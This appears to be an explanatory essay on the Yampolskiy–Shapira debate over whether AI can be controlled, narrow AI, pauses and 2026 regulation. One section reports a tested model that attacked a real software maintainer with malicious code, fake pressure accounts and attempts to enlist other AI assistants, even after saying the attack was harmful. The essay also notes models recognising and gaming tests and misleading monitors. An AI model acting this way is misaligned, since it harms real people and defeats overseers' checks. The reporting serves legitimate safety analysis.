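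Yampolskiy also quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who saw little evidence of impossibility. Christiano reasoned that early failures are weak evidence about how hard a problem is, unless they produce a proof that it cannot be solved. He added that such a proof would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems.

Yampolskiy's proofs show that nobody can have a guarantee covering every order, every program or every decision, but people rely on many things without such guarantees. He concedes that a system that gave up some capability for some control could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same paper that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. To conclude that imperfect control means near-certain doom, he needs the further argument that even small risks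 add up over an unlimited time.

### Evidence from present systems

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that this caused no real-world harm.

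The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

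Six of the seven models they tested often attacked even when, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but the researchers thought this might be partly because it suspected a test. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead the monitors developers use to catch misbehaviour.

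These results support Yampolskiy's worry that a system may be able to state a limit without respecting it. A plain instruction reduced the attacks from every sample to 12% of samples, which is a large improvement but still an alarming failure rate for a system that could do irreversible damage. We can't tell from either figure what a better training method might achieve, so the incident is evidence only that alignment is unsolved, which Shapira and Yampolskiy both already believe.

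Reassuring evidence has the opposite weakness. In October 2026 the independent evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

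Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment tests only because training has taught them to game the tests. If METR is right, Anthropic's models posed little risk in 2026 chiefly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that limit would not apply to a superintelligence.

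## Could narrow AI or a pause prevent the outcome they fear?

If today's models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, deliberately limiting AI is one way to stay safe. Yampolskiy wants developers to build narrow AI for particular problems and never build general superintelligence. Shapira supports a pause. The debate also included a "Breeding Program Proposal", but Doom Debates gives only the chapter title.

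### One disease at a time

Yampolskiy argued for narrow AI on Triggernometry (2026), when the host Francis Foster asked whether AI might cure cancer. He said people can have such benefits without general superintelligence by building a "superintelligent cancer curing AI" for one disease at a time. His example was protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. He said that a narrow system solved it and that the people behind it won Nobel Prizes and made money for Google.

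He is therefore concerned with how broad a system is and who makes the decisions, not with superhuman ability itself. A narrow tool deals with a specific problem, and a person decides when to use it. He contrasts such tools with AGI, which he describes as a "drop-in employee" that can join any company and start helping within weeks, and with agents that decide for themselves what to do.

The boundary between narrow and general AI is not always clear. Yampolskiy is optimistic about narrow AI in fields ranging from health and longevity to politics, according to Foresight Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy*. But a system that gave good political advice would need to understand economics, law and what influences voters, so it would hardly be narrow. A system can also become general even if its training task sounds narrow, as large language models did by learning to predict the next word of a text.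 A law that protected narrow AI would therefore have to be based on what the finished system can do.

Yampolskiy's complaints about general models suggest why he thinks narrow ones are easier to test. He says developers study a general model as biologists study a new species, because nobody specified what it would be able to do. He also says that models learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them, since developers retrain or replace the ones that fail. A protein-folding program leaves much less room for surprises because it takes a sequence and returns a shape, which researchers can compare with one measured in a laboratory. A wrong answer may waste a chemist's time, but the program cannot do anything except predict shapes.

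Narrow AI can still be dangerous when people misuse it. Yampolskiy worries about AI that hacks power plants and banks, or imitates a relative's voice to ask for money. Foster suggested a narrow AI that detects such fakes. Yampolskiy answered that forgers would use whatever flaws it detected to improve their next fake. This arms race would continue even if the world built only narrow AI.

### A drug and an enzyme

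Insilico Medicine, a company that develops drugs with AI, is a good example of what Yampolskiy has in mind. On 9 September 2026, it gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before a company applies for approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the company called this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

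A molecule suggested by a general model would have to pass the same trial as one suggested by a narrow model, so the case does not show that narrow AI is the safer way to find drugs. It does suggest that patients might lose less than one would expect from giving up general AI. If a drug spends years in trials, a more intelligent designer can shorten only part of the wait, unless AI also speeds up the trials.

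Anthropic used a general-purpose model for its own biological search. It announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that nobody yet knew what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on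 users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

Whoever deserves the credit, a general model did a long search through genetic data, a job biologists have usually written specialised programs to do. One case is not enough to conclude that general models will replace those programs, and a general agent may run them itself. That would do little to ease Yampolskiy's concern, because a general agent with many narrow tools has all the breadth he wants to avoid.

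He expects money to push developers towards general systems, since a tool for one disease could never justify investment on the current scale. On Triggernometry, he estimated that free physical and mental labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He said investors are putting trillions into companies that earn only $15 billion because the companies promise them free labour within two years.

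### Would self-interest stop developers?

Yampolskiy thinks the people who run AI companies have a selfish reason to stop. They are young and rich, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else. There would not even be history books to record them as villains. He applies the same reasoning to countries, and calls it the "dumbest argument ever" to say that China will build superintelligence if America does not.

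His other host, Konstantin Kisin, put that claim more carefully, saying that AI will be a powerful weapon before it becomes superintelligent and that a country without it may be at the mercy of its enemies. Yampolskiy conceded that this made sense in the short term, for smarter drones for example, but he thought such tools would soon become general.

A simple calculation shows when self-interest is enough. Suppose a developer thinks that superintelligence has a probability *d* of killing everyone, no matter who builds it. If the developer holds back, a rival builds it anyway with probability *r*. Let *L* be what the developer loses in a catastrophe and *G* what it gains by building superintelligence safely, and count every other outcome as zero. Building is then the better bet if

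(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L*

| Chance of doom if built (*d*) | Chance that a rival builds it anyway (*r*) | Gain needed to make building worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 99.999% | 0% | About 100,000 times the loss |
| 99.999% | 90% | About 10,000 times the loss |
| 20% | 0% | A quarter of the loss |
| 20% | 90% | One-fortieth of the loss |
| Anything below 100% | 100% | Any gain at all |

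Yampolskiy's argument is overwhelming for a developer who shares his estimate and thinks rivals might hold back. It is much weaker for one who puts the chance of doom at 20%, one of the figures Axios attributed to leading researchers. It fails if a rival is certain to go ahead, because holding back would not save anyone. Yampolskiy explains Elon Musk's change of course in roughly this way. Musk once warned that AI developers were summoning a demon, but in Yampolskiy's account he realised he was failing to stop them and decided that the successful project might as well be his own.

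The calculation also applies to Kisin's comparison to nuclear weapons, where each country gains by cheating on an agreement whatever the others do. Yampolskiy replied that a nuclear power still has to decide to fire, whereas creating an uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to kill everyone. Nobody gains by cheating if that outcome is nearly certain, but a government that thinks the risk is 20% may well be tempted.

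Yampolskiy accepts that companies will probably need outside pressure to pause. He noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said his company would pause if others slowed down. He argued that a government-ordered halt might even suit the leading company, because it would keep its lead for good.

### A pause or a permanent ban

Shapira appears to think alignment can be solved, so a pause could end once researchers had solved it. Yampolskiy thinks control is impossible, so in his view the halt has to be permanent, though it would only have to cover general superintelligence.

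He hopes for a deal between the United States and China. He suspects that China would stop if America signalled that it was not entering an arms race, because China's leaders are scientists and engineers while America's politicians are lawyers. Scientists from the two countries already talk informally and agree about the danger, he said, and the Chinese scientists could not take part without their government's approval. This is weak evidence, since a government can let its scientists discuss a danger without promising to give anything up.

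Yampolskiy has reason to expect less from ordinary regulation. He complained that the American government was trying to speed AI up by providing more computing power and more scientists. If he is right about control, it is also true that no company could ever prove its superintelligence safe before building it. A rule requiring that proof would either work as a ban or let companies proceed on inadequate evidence.

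Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for an enforced halt in a 2023 article for *TIME*. He called for a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track AI chip sales and be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, by airstrike if necessary. Shapira debated the article with John Alioto on *Doom Debates!*, in an episode with a chapter titled "Same Structure as Any International Law Proposal". The comparison is fair, because any treaty that forbids something dangerous needs a way to deal with states that cheat. In the 2026 interview about his 50%, Shapira also discussed how critics misrepresent the passage on airstrikes. Yudkowsky was writing about states enforcing an agreement, not private violence.

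Enforcement addresses the weakness in the argument from self-interest because a country can risk holding back if it can see that its rivals are doing the same, which lowers *r* in the calculation above. A treaty would also address the deadly rivalry that Shapira expects even between aligned systems, which better alignment research would not remove.

Inspectors would need to know who is using large amounts of computing power and for what. Congressman Bill Foster, a physicist, said on The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* in December 2025 that such checks could be a safety net, but warned that anonymous, encrypted computing could let rogue people or rogue AI systems work undetected.

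Neither Yampolskiy nor Shapira seems to expect a lasting halt. Yampolskiy said that America and China "could and should" make a deal, but also that humanity knows the right answers and is making the wrong decisions. Shapira forecasts superintelligence within roughly ten years, which leaves little time for a long pause. If we ignore disasters from weaker AI, his 50% probability of doom by 2050 also implies at most an even chance that nobody builds superintelligence by then.

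Campaigners have struggled to turn public sympathy into pressure. In March 2026, after a gathering of PauseAI volunteers in Brussels, Sherman asked why hardly anyone was turning up to campaign when 80% of the public was supportive. Two months earlier he had interviewed Peter Sparber, who once helped the tobacco industry fight regulation. Sparber told The AI Risk Network that AI companies were using the same methods to delay and weaken laws, and that only financial risk, such as legal liability, would change their behaviour.

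### Cheaper computing and lost benefits

Even a treaty that worked at first would get harder to enforce as computing became cheaper. If the cost of training a particular system halves every year, a project that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in ten years. Inspectors can watch the organisations able to spend $1 billion on AI because there are few of them, but many more can spend $1 million. Yudkowsky meant his limit on computing power to fall over the years for this reason.

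A treaty could slow the fall in AI training costs by restricting chip production and research into better training methods. But Yampolskiy also wants a great deal of narrow AI, and many of the chips it needs can also train general systems. Shapira's pause could work if researchers solve alignment before enforcement breaks down, but a permanent ban would have to be enforced indefinitely.

A pause would also delay any benefits general AI might bring. Shapira has discussed this on his programme, in a chapter called "Misuse, Surveillance, and the Real Costs of Pausing AI". Surveillance is a serious drawback, since inspectors able to find every secret training project would also have considerable power over other computer users.

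The number of lives lost to a delay is easier to estimate. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent every death. A ten-year delay would then mean 600 million preventable deaths, about 7% of the people now alive. If the delay lowered the probability of extinction by more than seven percentage points, say from 50% to 42%, it would save more lives on average than it lost, even without counting future generations. For someone who puts doom at 1%, no delay could lower the risk by that much. Someone who agrees with Yampolskiy would think waiting loses almost no lives, because they expect superintelligence to bring destruction instead of cures.

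### The halts of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

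These halts show that a leading company can stop when something alarms it, but they are very different from the pause Shapira supports. OpenAI decided when to stop and restart, no inspector could have punished it for carrying on, and its rivals were free to continue. The September halt lasted eleven days and led to better containment, whereas a binding international pause would have to last for years despite opposition from some of the companies and governments it covered.

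On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is close to Yampolskiy's argument from self-interest. But they expect developers to be able to move from one limit to the next, while Yampolskiy believes the safeguards needed for superintelligence cannot exist.

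The companies would also need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p_i* to each word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p_i*)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without improving its ability to predict text.

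Any agreement between competitors also carries a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The allegation is unproven, but the suit threatens the step Yampolskiy is counting on, an agreement among the companies to stop. A law requiring all of them to stop would avoid the problem.

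Congress had not passed such a law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compared three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
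| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the incident behind OpenAI's September halt, because it involved an unreleased research model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Yampolskiy and Shapira want, because evaluators would be present during development and the government could slow the pace. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied until mid-2028. Yampolskiy had said in April 2026 that AGI could be a year or two away. None of the three bills would bind a developer in China.
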